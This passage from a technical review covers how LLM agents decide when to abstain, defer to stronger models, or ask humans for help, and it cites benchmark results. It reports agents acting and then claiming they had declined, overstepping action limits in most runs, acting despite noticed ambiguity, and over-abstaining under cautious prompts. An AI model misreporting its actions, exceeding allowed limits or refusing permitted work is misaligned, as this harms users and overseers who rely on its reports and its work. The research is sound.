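| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
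| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness on average. The six open models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.04, so the overall loss was 0.03.

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for Claude 4 Sonnet, which quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks with almost no loss. But every scenario had a gap in the instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent quit an ordinary task. Quitting also improves the safety score almost automatically, since an agent that makes no risky tool calls scores 3. The experiment used no probability or ranking, so it shows only that the prompt helped some models in risky situations.

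### Abstaining too often

To detect over-abstention, a test has to include tasks that the agent should complete. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two conflicting records. The agent should complete one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

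The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired score as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 59.4%, but was more cautious, correctly handling 76.5% of the tasks it should complete and 79.0% of those it should decline. Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, with 91.7% on tasks it should complete and 43.6% on those it should decline. Models were no better at abstaining from tasks that changed records than from tasks that only read them. The agents made all these decisions themselves, without any numerical estimate of success.

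Stronger instructions can make a model that abstains too rarely abstain too often. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AbstainEQA, which contains 1,636 unanswerable questions about indoor scenes and 1,636 answerable ones. An unanswerable question might ask what is on the white cabinet when the scene has several white cabinets. People recognised 91% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43%.

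For an agent that explores a building before answering, a detailed prompt about when to abstain raised this rate from 27% to 99%, but it did so by making the agent abstain on nearly every question. Only half of its abstentions were on unanswerable questions, the same share as if it had always abstained, since half the questions in the set were unanswerable. The share of correct responses fell from 52% to 24%.

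Coding agents can make a similar mistake. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports that required no code changes, and the agents often changed the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first reduced these unnecessary changes, but the agents then also left partly fixed bugs unfinished.

### Acting despite doubts

Agents sometimes notice a problem and carry on. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Under the milder prompt, the agent recognised the ambiguity, guessed that the first address was the main one and sent the money. Liu and colleagues found that when a problem emerged during a run, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's response. In 2.6% of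 all the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then said it had declined.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their stated confidence. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

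*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) found that irrelevant detail can also lead models to answer instead of abstaining. One question, for example, was whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Twelve models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% when they also saw a panel of market indicators, although their stated probabilities barely changed. Panels of invented numbers had about the same effect as real ones.

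Most of these answers were cautious, though. Only 7.5% of the responses with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, and a forecast near 50% is a fairly reasonable answer to such a question. It also helped a great deal when Aggarwal asked the models to judge first whether a question was predictable. They classified 90% of the questions as unpredictable and then answered only 0.4% of those.

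*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simple grid worlds, where some failures seem to come from how agents turn information into actions rather than from missing information. A better confidence estimate won't prevent such failures if the agent still makes the final decision.

### Training the agent or adding a separate policy

Training agents on examples of when to abstain may teach them the wrong cues. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that then recognised 83% of the unanswerable questions, with few false alarms. It did just as well when they replaced the images with random ones, and a classifier that only counted words matched it. The model had learned which phrasings tend to appear in unanswerable questions, even though whether a question is answerable can depend on the room.

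Aggarwal had more success training a small model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model stopped answering the unpredictable market questions but still answered the ones it could resolve from the data. However, when the required output format didn't allow any reasoning, one trained version answered all 48 unpredictable questions.

Another response is to leave the agent unchanged and let a separate program decide when to abstain. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, which improved the score of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash's score, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.517 to −0.169. But every model still scored worse than always abstaining, which scores zero, because the models' stated confidence was far too high and a separate program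 can't correct that.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain on single factual questions. They used reinforcement learning to train some versions of the model to answer or say "I don't know". They also trained a selector to estimate whether the original model's answers were correct, calibrated its estimates on other questions, and released an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. They compared the selector with a filter that used the original model's own calibrated confidence.

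On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Lowering a threshold could also raise coverage, but it would normally raise risk too, so the selector must have ranked answers better. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, although the training was fairly short. The selector did worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where it scored lower than always abstaining would have. It must have been overconfident there, since it released only answers whose estimated probability of being correct was above the threshold.

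A trained agent has a single level of coverage, while a selector's coverage varies with its threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends setting the threshold so that the selector's coverage matches the agent's before comparing their risks.

A separate policy can also decide when to abstain without using a probability. For *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a checkpoint that intercepts every tool call. It blocks the call if required information is missing, if it can't confirm the current state of the system, or if a separate language model finds that the user hasn't approved the action. They tested seven models on 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios in personnel management and server operations.

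With no safety policy, GPT-4o blocked 53% of the hazardous actions and completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks. Adding cautious instructions to its prompt raised blocking to 83%, but it completed only one safe task. With the checkpoint, it blocked 90% and completed 22 safe tasks. The same cautious instructions made GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models both safer and more useful. The checkpoint gave the highest blocking rate for all seven models, but the hazardous scenarios contained the same kinds of gap that it was built to detect.

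Such a checkpoint would not stop the refund agent from returning the wrong tablet. If the customer approves the return without reading it closely, the form is complete, the order exists and the approval is explicit, so the call passes all three checks. To catch that mistake, the policy also needs an estimate of whether the run will succeed.

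## Sending hard steps to a stronger model or a checker

When confidence in the agent's next step is low but the step is worth the extra cost, the controller can send it to a stronger model or check the proposed action first instead of abstaining.

### Whole tasks and single steps

Most routers pick a model once, before the task starts, when the shop has only the customer's first message. If that message just asks to return a tablet, the task looks easy and the router picks a small, cheap model. The difficulty appears later, when the customer asks for the refund on a Mastercard. A router that decides at every step can use the small model for lookups and switch to the large one when the payment method becomes a problem.

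*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 scripted tasks involving calendars, email, files and search, averaging 4.1 steps each. The step-level router, STEPGATE, estimates the probability that the small model's proposed action is wrong. If the probability is low, the action goes ahead; if it is in the middle range, the small model gets one chance to check or revise the action; and if it is high, the stronger model takes the step. Actions that change records need a lower probability of error to go ahead.

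| Method | Steps taken by the stronger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
| Whole-task router | 30% | 57% |
| Random choice of steps | 30% | 60% |
| STEPGATE | 30% | 69% |
| Stronger model only | 100% | 82% |

STEPGATE beat the whole-task router by 12 points (95% interval 2 to 22). Its 9-point lead over choosing steps at random could be due to chance (95% interval −0.6 to 18.8). The whole-task router was also a weak baseline, because it did no better than picking tasks at random. Sending a random 30% of tasks to the stronger model would complete about 0.30 × 82% + 0.70 × 48% = 58% of all tasks.

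Routing also needs a gap in success rate between the two models. In a separate test on single function calls, a larger local model succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the stronger model. A trained router reached 90.4%, slightly below the 90.8% for random routing.

*AgentRouter* (2026) points out that the choice of model at one step affects the quality of the context at the next. If the small model opens the wrong order at step 4, the large model may still be working from that order at step 9. In *SWE-Router* (2026), a router for coding tasks, the large model starts again from the original task, because reading the small model's reasoning can bias it towards the same mistakes. Restarting discards the small model's work and does not undo any changes the agent has already made to a shop's records. *AgentCollab* (2026) keeps the history. When the small model judges that it is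 no longer making progress, the large model takes over for a limited number of steps and re-examines what has happened so far.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a router to take account of how well the other model would do. Lin and colleagues write the objective as minimising the average of

(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m(x), y) + c)

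Here x is the case and y is the correct answer. The first model answers f(x), and the expert, which may be a person or another model, answers m(x). The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, c is the cost of asking the expert, and r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The best rule is to defer when the first model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus c. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the same condition another way: defer when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the expert's fee.

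This can mean deferring to the large model when the small model is fairly confident, but not when it is very unsure. Suppose a failed refund costs the shop $50 and having the large model finish the run costs an extra $2. One customer wants to return "the black one" but owns two black tablets. Either model would have to guess and would be right half the time, so deferring wastes $2, and the agent should ask the customer which tablet they mean. Another customer's request depends on a complicated gift-card rule, which the small model applies correctly 90% of the time and the large model 99%. Deferring this request saves an expected 0.09 × $50 = $4.50, more than twice the extra cost.

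The objective counts the first model's losses only on the cases it keeps, so the model can learn to specialise in those cases. But Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common training methods based on confidence may fail to find the best combination of model and deferral rule, even with unlimited data. They solved this by treating "defer" as an extra label the model can choose.

In practice, routers often don't estimate the large model's chance of success on each task. The full rule in *SWE-Router* subtracts a weighted cost from each model's estimated chance of success and compares the results, with the small model's estimate based on its run so far. In its experiments, however, *SWE-Router* treats the large model's chance of success as a constant, so the rule becomes a threshold on the small model's estimate. This shortcut is reasonable only if the large model's chance of success varies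 little between tasks.

### How R2V-Agent chooses a step

In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) derive the routing threshold from the costs of the two models and the penalty for a missed failure. They first train a small model to imitate successful runs of a large one, and then to prefer better actions to worse ones. They train the router only after they finish training the small model, so that the router learns from the failures of the exact model it will work with.

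At each step, the small model proposes five actions, and a checking program scores each one from 0 to 1. The router receives 15 features that describe the small model's uncertainty about its words, the level and spread of the five scores, the agreement between the proposals, the step's position in the run, and the length of the context and the goal. A small neural network turns these features into p, the estimated probability that the run will fail if the small model continues.

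The labels come from runs that the small model completed alone. Every step of a failed run is labeled y = 1, and every step of a successful run is labeled y = 0. The training objective has three parts.

- The routing cost is c_S(1 − p) + c_L p + κy(1 − p). A step costs c_S with the small model and c_L with the teacher, and κ is the penalty for leaving a step of a failing run to the small model. During training, p also serves as the share of the step that goes to the teacher.
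- The Brier term, (p − y)², pushes p towards the true probability of failure.
- The tail-risk constraint limits the average cost under the worst conditions. Hemadri and colleagues replay the tasks with random disturbances, such as failing tools and missing output. If the average costs under five sets of disturbances were 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, the overall mean would be 2, but the average over the worst 20% would be 5. Limiting the second number discourages a router that is cheap on most runs and fails badly whenever a tool breaks.

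After training, the router sends a step to the teacher if

p ≥ (c_L − c_S) / κ

Suppose a step costs $0.01 with the small model and $0.50 with the teacher, matching the 50-to-1 ratio in the experiments, and the penalty κ is $2.50. The threshold for p is 0.49/2.50 = 0.196. At p = 0.25, the expected penalty is about $0.63, which exceeds the extra $0.49 for the teacher, so the step goes to the teacher. At p = 0.10, the expected penalty is $0.25, so the step stays with the small model.

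The $2.50 penalty applies at every step, so a failed 20-step run incurs $50 in total. The threshold of 0.196 therefore suits a run in which the teacher has to take every step. If one teacher step could prevent the failure, the right threshold would be 0.49/50, or about 1%.

The formula also assumes that a step given to the teacher never incurs the penalty. If 10% of these steps still ended in failure, the threshold should rise by 0.10, to 0.296. Learning to defer would account for these failures in the expert's loss.

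Hemadri and colleagues prove that errors in p raise the average cost per step by at most κ times the average distance between p and the true probability. As with Chow's rule, an error adds cost only if it puts p on the wrong side of the threshold. The added cost is then κ times the distance from the true probability to the threshold. That distance can't exceed the error in p, because the threshold lies between p and the true probability. With κ = $2.50 and an average error of 0.04, the added cost averages at most $0.10 per step.

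On TerminalBench, the router's ECE was 0.162. Apart from sampling noise, the average error is at least as large as the ECE, so the bound there is at least $0.40 per step. That is close to the full extra cost of calling the teacher, so the bound gives little reassurance.

### What the router gains and what it saves

Hemadri and colleagues tested R2V-Agent with four small models on TerminalBench, HumanEval+ (Python problems) and ALFWorld (household tasks), which they call TextWorld. The table gives average success rates, with the teacher's share of steps in brackets.

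| Router | HumanEval+ | TextWorld | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
| Word uncertainty only | 92.9% (0.8%) | 64.6% (0%) | 87.4% (4.1%) |
| Fixed rules on check scores | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| R2V-Agent | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
| Oracle | 98.6% (8.1%) | 98.6% (35.4%) | 97.8% (18.4%) |
| Teacher only | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

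The oracle uses advance information about which runs the small model would fail, which no real router could have. R2V-Agent came close to the oracle on TextWorld, where word uncertainty alone was useless and the fixed rules sent almost everything to the teacher. On TerminalBench, R2V-Agent used about half as many teacher steps as the fixed rules, but its success rate was 1.7 points lower. The oracle did better still with far fewer teacher steps.

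R2V-Agent reduced errors compared with the small model, but compared with the teacher it only saved money. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of a failure. With the prices above, 20-step runs and a $50 failure, the TerminalBench results imply these average costs per run:

| Router | Model calls | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $0.20 | $9.45 | $9.65 |
| Word uncertainty only | $0.61 | $6.30 | $6.91 |
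| Fixed rules on check scores | $6.80 | $2.50 | $9.30 |
| R2V-Agent | $3.59 | $3.35 | $6.94 |
| Teacher only | $10.00 | $0.95 | $10.95 |

At these prices, the simple uncertainty rule costs about the same as R2V-Agent. R2V-Agent is the better choice if a failure costs between about $50 and $134. Above that, using the teacher for everything is cheapest.

The TerminalBench figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 14 tasks, which Hemadri and colleagues repeated with different disturbances. Use of the teacher also varied widely between small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, R2V-Agent used the teacher for 16.3% of steps and reached 95.7% success. With Llama-3.1-8B, it used the teacher for 67.2% of steps and reached 95.5%.

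### What the failure labels leave out

Suppose the refund agent opens the right order, picks the wrong tablet at step 9 and files the return at step 15. Every step gets the label 1, including the harmless customer lookup at step 1 and the closing message at step 20. These labels are correct for estimating whether the run will fail, but they don't indicate whether the teacher would have succeeded. The teacher couldn't have succeeded after step 15, yet a well-calibrated router would still estimate a high failure risk at step 16 and pay for a call to the teacher.

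This probably matters less in these benchmarks than it would in a shop. The teacher completes about 98% of the tasks when it works alone from the start, so it can do most of the tasks that the small model fails. It is less clear how often the teacher can recover after taking over halfway.

The reported success rates may only be estimates of what routing would achieve. Hemadri and colleagues list the evaluation as an offline stage that takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. That is too short to rerun the tasks with a large model taking over, so the rates appear to come from recorded runs. A live test could give different results.

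Other routers use signals tied more closely to individual steps. Younesi labels a step by whether the small model's own action was wrong, which would separate the customer lookup from the choice of tablet. *TRIM* (2026), a router for multi-step reasoning, uses scores from a model trained to judge partial solutions. Both signals can locate a mistake more precisely, but neither shows that the stronger model would avoid it.

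*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) gets closer by training the router on whether the two models choose different actions. The same model can also choose different actions on repeated attempts, so the method corrects for this. The correction clearly helped in WebShop, where the strong model was capable, but made almost no difference on BFCL function calls, where the strong model struggled too. When the models disagree, a handover would change the action, but it improves the action only if the strong model is usually right. To measure the improvement directly, a developer has to run both models from the same prefix, as in the ALFWorld replays used to estimate intervention advantage.

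### Checking when confidence is low

A controller can also have the same model reconsider its action. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's stated confidence to decide when to do this. The method needs no training and has two modes.

In memory mode, the agent writes a confidence and a short explanation of its doubts along with each action, and both stay in its context. If the refund agent notes at step 4 that it isn't sure it has the right order, it can still read that note when it prepares the return at step 15.

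Reflection mode starts when the stated confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.80 and 0.95. The controller holds back the action and prompts the model to address the doubts it has just described. It samples three new answers, each with a confidence, and scores each distinct action by summing its confidences and dividing by three. If two answers are for order A, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one is for order B, with 0.95, order A wins by 0.50 to 0.32. If the best score is still below the threshold and the agent was using only its most recent steps, the controller loads the full history and tries again.

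Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Self-check at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote of six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Memory mode only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection mode only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both modes | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflection accounts for most of the gain. Some of that gain may come from sampling several answers, since majority voting alone achieved more than half of the improvement in both environments. In ALFWorld, the full method beat voting by 4.8 points, or about seven tasks, which could be due to chance. The self-check baseline didn't sample three alternatives, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the confidence trigger contributed.

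In ALFWorld, the full method succeeded where the ordinary agent failed on 14.3% of all tasks (about 20) and failed where the ordinary agent succeeded on 3.6% (about 5). In one of those failures, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly too low, which triggered reflection. It then began to wonder whether the pen was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps.

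Reflection also made confidence less reliable in some runs. Confidence often rose more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, because reflection had reinforced a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". In their tests of different thresholds, confidence rose after more than 90% of reflections. A controller that used confidence after reflection to approve a refund would therefore need to calibrate it separately from confidence before reflection.

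The threshold strongly affects how much computation the method uses. In an ALFWorld test with the full history, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased success from 87.9% to 92.1%, but also increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 35.5% to 77.3%. Raising it again to 0.95 triggered slightly more reflection and lowered success to 90.0%. The threshold came from trial runs rather than from weighing extra computation against failures, so the method doesn't need calibrated confidence. It needs confidence to be lower on the steps where another attempt helps, and Zhang and colleagues found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters were less able to express uncertainty usefully.

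### Combining checks under a shared budget

Several doubtful signals together may justify an expensive call when one alone might not. *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VEROIC, a controller that combines such signals into a belief, the probability that a cheap model's response is reliable. The signals include yes-or-no checks, such as whether code passes a test, and soft scores, such as agreement between repeated answers. VEROIC updates the belief with Bayes' rule after each response.

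Suppose the belief is 0.70 before a check that 95% of reliable responses pass, along with 40% of unreliable ones. If the response passes, the belief becomes

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.85

If it fails, the belief drops to 0.16. The controller then decides whether to return the response or call a stronger model, taking into account a budget shared by a sequence of 500 requests. Each call to the stronger model leaves less of the budget for later requests, so the training objective penalizes budget use. The controller therefore learns to pass up small gains and save the stronger model for responses that need it more.

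VEROIC did slightly better than simpler routers given the same budget. With Llama-3.1-8B as the smaller model and the 70B version as the stronger one, it solved 92.4% of GSM8K maths problems, compared with 91.2% for a trained risk predictor with a threshold and 90.4% for a plain confidence threshold. Across seven benchmarks and two pairs of models, it beat the risk predictor by 0.2 to 1.2 points, or one to six requests in 500. Yuan and colleagues set the budget at 0.05 and counted each call to the stronger model as 0.20, so about a quarter of requests could use that model if the units are the same. The budget can't mean that only 5% of requests could use it, because that would raise success by at most 5 points, and access to the stronger model raised success on HumanEval by 6.0 points.

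Yuan and colleagues tested VEROIC on separate questions, not on the steps of an agent's run. VEROIC carries its belief from one request to the next, which should help more when an error at one step makes the next step less reliable.

### When a check repeats the same error

The calculation above goes wrong if the controller counts the same evidence twice. If an identical check passes again and the controller treats the second pass as independent, its belief rises from 0.85 to 0.93, although it has learned nothing new. Asking a model to review its own work can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues note that models can't reliably identify their own errors, so reflection helps only if the model has a fairly good idea of where it went wrong.

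If the refund agent has opened the wrong order, it may correctly confirm that the proposed return matches that order. Three more samples from the same context may agree, and so may a stronger model that reads only the same transcript. A better check would list all four of the customer's orders and compare them with the customer's description of the tablet. This check could reveal the mistake because it doesn't depend on which order the agent chose.

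The checkers in R2V-Agent show how much the source of evidence can matter. For HumanEval+, the checker runs the proposed code on a quick test, and its average score separated successful from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.856. For TerminalBench, it only reads the existing terminal output and looks at the type of command, and the AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. A command can run without an error and still be wrong, just as the shop's software can accept a return for the wrong tablet.

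## Asking a human for help

A stronger model or a better check can't supply a fact that nobody has written down. For example, a shop's records may show that a customer bought two tablets, but only the customer knows which one they want to return.

### Clarification, approval and handover

An agent can ask a person to clarify the request, approve an action or take over the task. Each kind of help addresses a different kind of uncertainty.

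| Request | Example | What it can settle | Who continues the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "Which tablet do you want to return?" | What the user wants | The agent |
| Approval | "May I refund $989.70 to the gift card?" | Whether one proposed action is acceptable | The agent, if the answer is yes |
| Handover | "Please finish this case." | Whether the rest of the task is beyond the agent | The person |

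Clarification helps when the request is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues point out that searching for more information can't resolve this kind of ambiguity, and that it is wasteful to ask users for facts they may not know. If the refund agent doesn't know which of four orders contains the tablet, it can look in the shop's records. The customer may not remember an order number, so asking for it could annoy them without helping the agent.

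*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt to separate the two cases. At each step, the agent gives separate numbers for how unclear the request is and how confident it is in its next action. The agent is also instructed to consider whether the user would accept any option for a detail left open or probably has one in mind. If the request is unclear, the agent should ask the user. If the request is clear but the agent has little confidence in its action, it would do better to look something up or hand over.

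Approval can be useful even when the agent is confident, because the reviewer may know about a risk the agent has missed. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't decide which actions need approval. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions for managing software systems. In 56–68% of runs, the agent overstepped at least one limit on its actions. The agents were barely less likely to take an action when there were signs that it could cause widespread damage. A shop can avoid relying on the agent's judgment by requiring approval for every call to the payment tool above a set amount.

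Handover suits cases where the agent lacks the skill or authority to finish, provided it hasn't already done something the person can't undo.

### Choosing the question

Suppose a customer with two tablets writes, "Please refund the tablet." From the conversation so far, the agent gives a 70% chance that they mean the large one and a 30% chance that they mean the small one. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

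H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.88

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The rule that Lin and colleagues give is to ask the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain(q) = H(θ | h) − average of H(θ | h, q, a)

Here θ is what the user wants, h is the prefix, q is a possible question and a is the answer. The average is over the user's possible answers, weighted by probability. The agent asks only if the largest gain outweighs the downside of asking.

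| Question | What the agent can expect | Average entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The large one or the small one?" | The answer settles it | 0 | 0.88 |
| "What is the order number?" | 20% of customers know it | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| "Why are you returning it?" | Five equally likely reasons, unrelated to size | 0.88 | 0 |

The agent is most uncertain about the reason for the return (2.3 bits of entropy), but knowing the reason wouldn't help it choose the tablet. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same idea in training by rewarding an agent for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, not for questions that just sound fluent or polite.

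The number of bits an answer provides doesn't measure how much the answer is worth. If returning the wrong tablet costs $50, guessing the large one costs $15 on average. Asking a question that settles the matter therefore saves $14 on average, if the strain on the customer's patience is valued at $1. If the shop didn't mind which tablet came back, the answer would still provide 0.88 bits but would save nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that information gain is a special case of a more general rule based on the value of information. The two rules agree when reducing uncertainty is the only goal, asking is free and acting reveals nothing. A shop that can estimate the cost of its mistakes should use the general rule.

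Judging each question separately can also make the agent decide against asking when it should ask. Suppose it needs two facts from a specialist, has a 50% chance of guessing each, and fails unless it gets both right. Each question costs $15 of the specialist's time. The first answer raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%, which is worth only $12.50, so an agent that considers only the next question never asks. But the second answer would be worth another $25, so the two answers together are worth $37.50 and cost $30. Lin and colleagues describe work by Suri and colleagues (2026) that treats clarification as a dialogue to manage over several turns instead of a single decision about whether to ask.

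### When to ask

The controller also has to decide when to ask. In the earlier example about stopping, with a success estimate of 0.80, handing over immediately cost $5 and waiting for the customer's next answer cost $2 on average. That calculation assumed the controller would get another chance to step in before the agent did anything irreversible.

Let w be the probability that the agent files the return before the controller can look again. If it does, the shop bears the full 20% risk of a $50 failure, or $10. The average cost of waiting is then

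(1 − w) × $2 + w × $10 = $2 + $8w

Waiting is better only if w is below 0.375. A controller that intercepts every call to the return tool makes w zero, so it can safely wait until the agent tries to file.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A small model proposes each action, and a controller calculates the model's uncertainty from its token probabilities. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model reconsiders the step from scratch and chooses the action. The same rule could send the step to an employee instead.

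Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold to produce a target number of requests. They recorded 100 runs in ALFWorld, tried every observed uncertainty value as a threshold, and kept the one that gave the target average per run. A shop whose employees had time for, say, one request per run could do the same. The method requires good ranking but not calibration. The actual number of requests can differ somewhat from the target because help at one step changes the agent's uncertainty at later steps.

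On 400 ALFWorld tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time on its own and 80.8% with help from GPT-5.2, which alone succeeded 78.3% of the time. When Qwen3-80B asked for help at random steps, with the same target number of requests, it succeeded 77.0% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from having help at all, and the 3.8-point advantage over random timing could be due to chance.

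The method would need changes before it could work well with people. Piatrashyn and colleagues sent about 15% of decisions to the larger model, or three to four requests per run at 24 steps per run. A model can easily handle that many requests, but it is a lot for an employee. The threshold is also the same at every step, so the system is as likely to request help with a harmless action as with an irreversible one that has the same uncertainty.

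An agent can find out what it needs to ask by starting the task first. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with gaps that become visible only as the agent works. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent made to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

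### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, a method that lets a robot ask for help while keeping its failure rate below a chosen limit. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles this in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible plans, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
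2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which plan is right. The probability it assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. The remaining options form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one plan, the robot carries it out. If it contains more than one, the robot asks the person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.15, the robot would ask for help if its confidence was 0.48 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one. It would act if those confidences were 0.85 and 0.10. Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using 400 scenarios in which they knew the right plan.

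If the user accepts a failure rate of ε, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios. This guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of the 400 calibration scenarios, provided the new scenarios come from the same distribution. The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly, so the robot can fail only if the prediction set omits the right plan. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration run by the lowest confidence the right plan received at any step. A threshold based on those scores keeps the right plan in the set at every step in at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs, so the method doesn't need to multiply confidences across steps.

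The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated. Worse confidence scores lead to larger prediction sets and more questions. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, still met the target but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, Google's model. These are the results for PaLM-2L on real robots:

| Task | Target success | Right plan | Task completed | Completed without help | How often the robot asked |
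|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food over several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Handling objects in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan often enough but sometimes failed to carry it out, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their total confidence reached a set level, got the plan right equally often but asked for help more often, in every food-sorting trial and 81% of kitchen trials. Even KnowNo needed a person in 92% of food-sorting trials, so a shop that met its failure limit this way would save little of its employees' time.

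*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) describes a robot that asks fewer unnecessary questions by predicting what the person might want and working out the best action for each possibility. It asks only if those actions differ. For example, a robot sorting a carrot doesn't need to ask whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", because the carrot goes in that bin either way. Users can also set several limits at once, such as one on failures and another on how often the robot asks. The method needed 5–30% less human help than the alternatives it was tested against.

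ReDAct dropped the prediction set, partly because scoring every possible action takes a lot of computation when there are many. It also lacks KnowNo's guarantee on success, since ReDAct's threshold controls only the average number of requests.

### Whether software agents ask when they should

Coding agents face similar choices when a task description leaves out details. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested them on a version of SWE-bench Verified with information missing. In their system, one agent looks for gaps in the instructions while another writes the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, gives the detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

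| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Separate agents for finding gaps and coding | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions | 70.4% |

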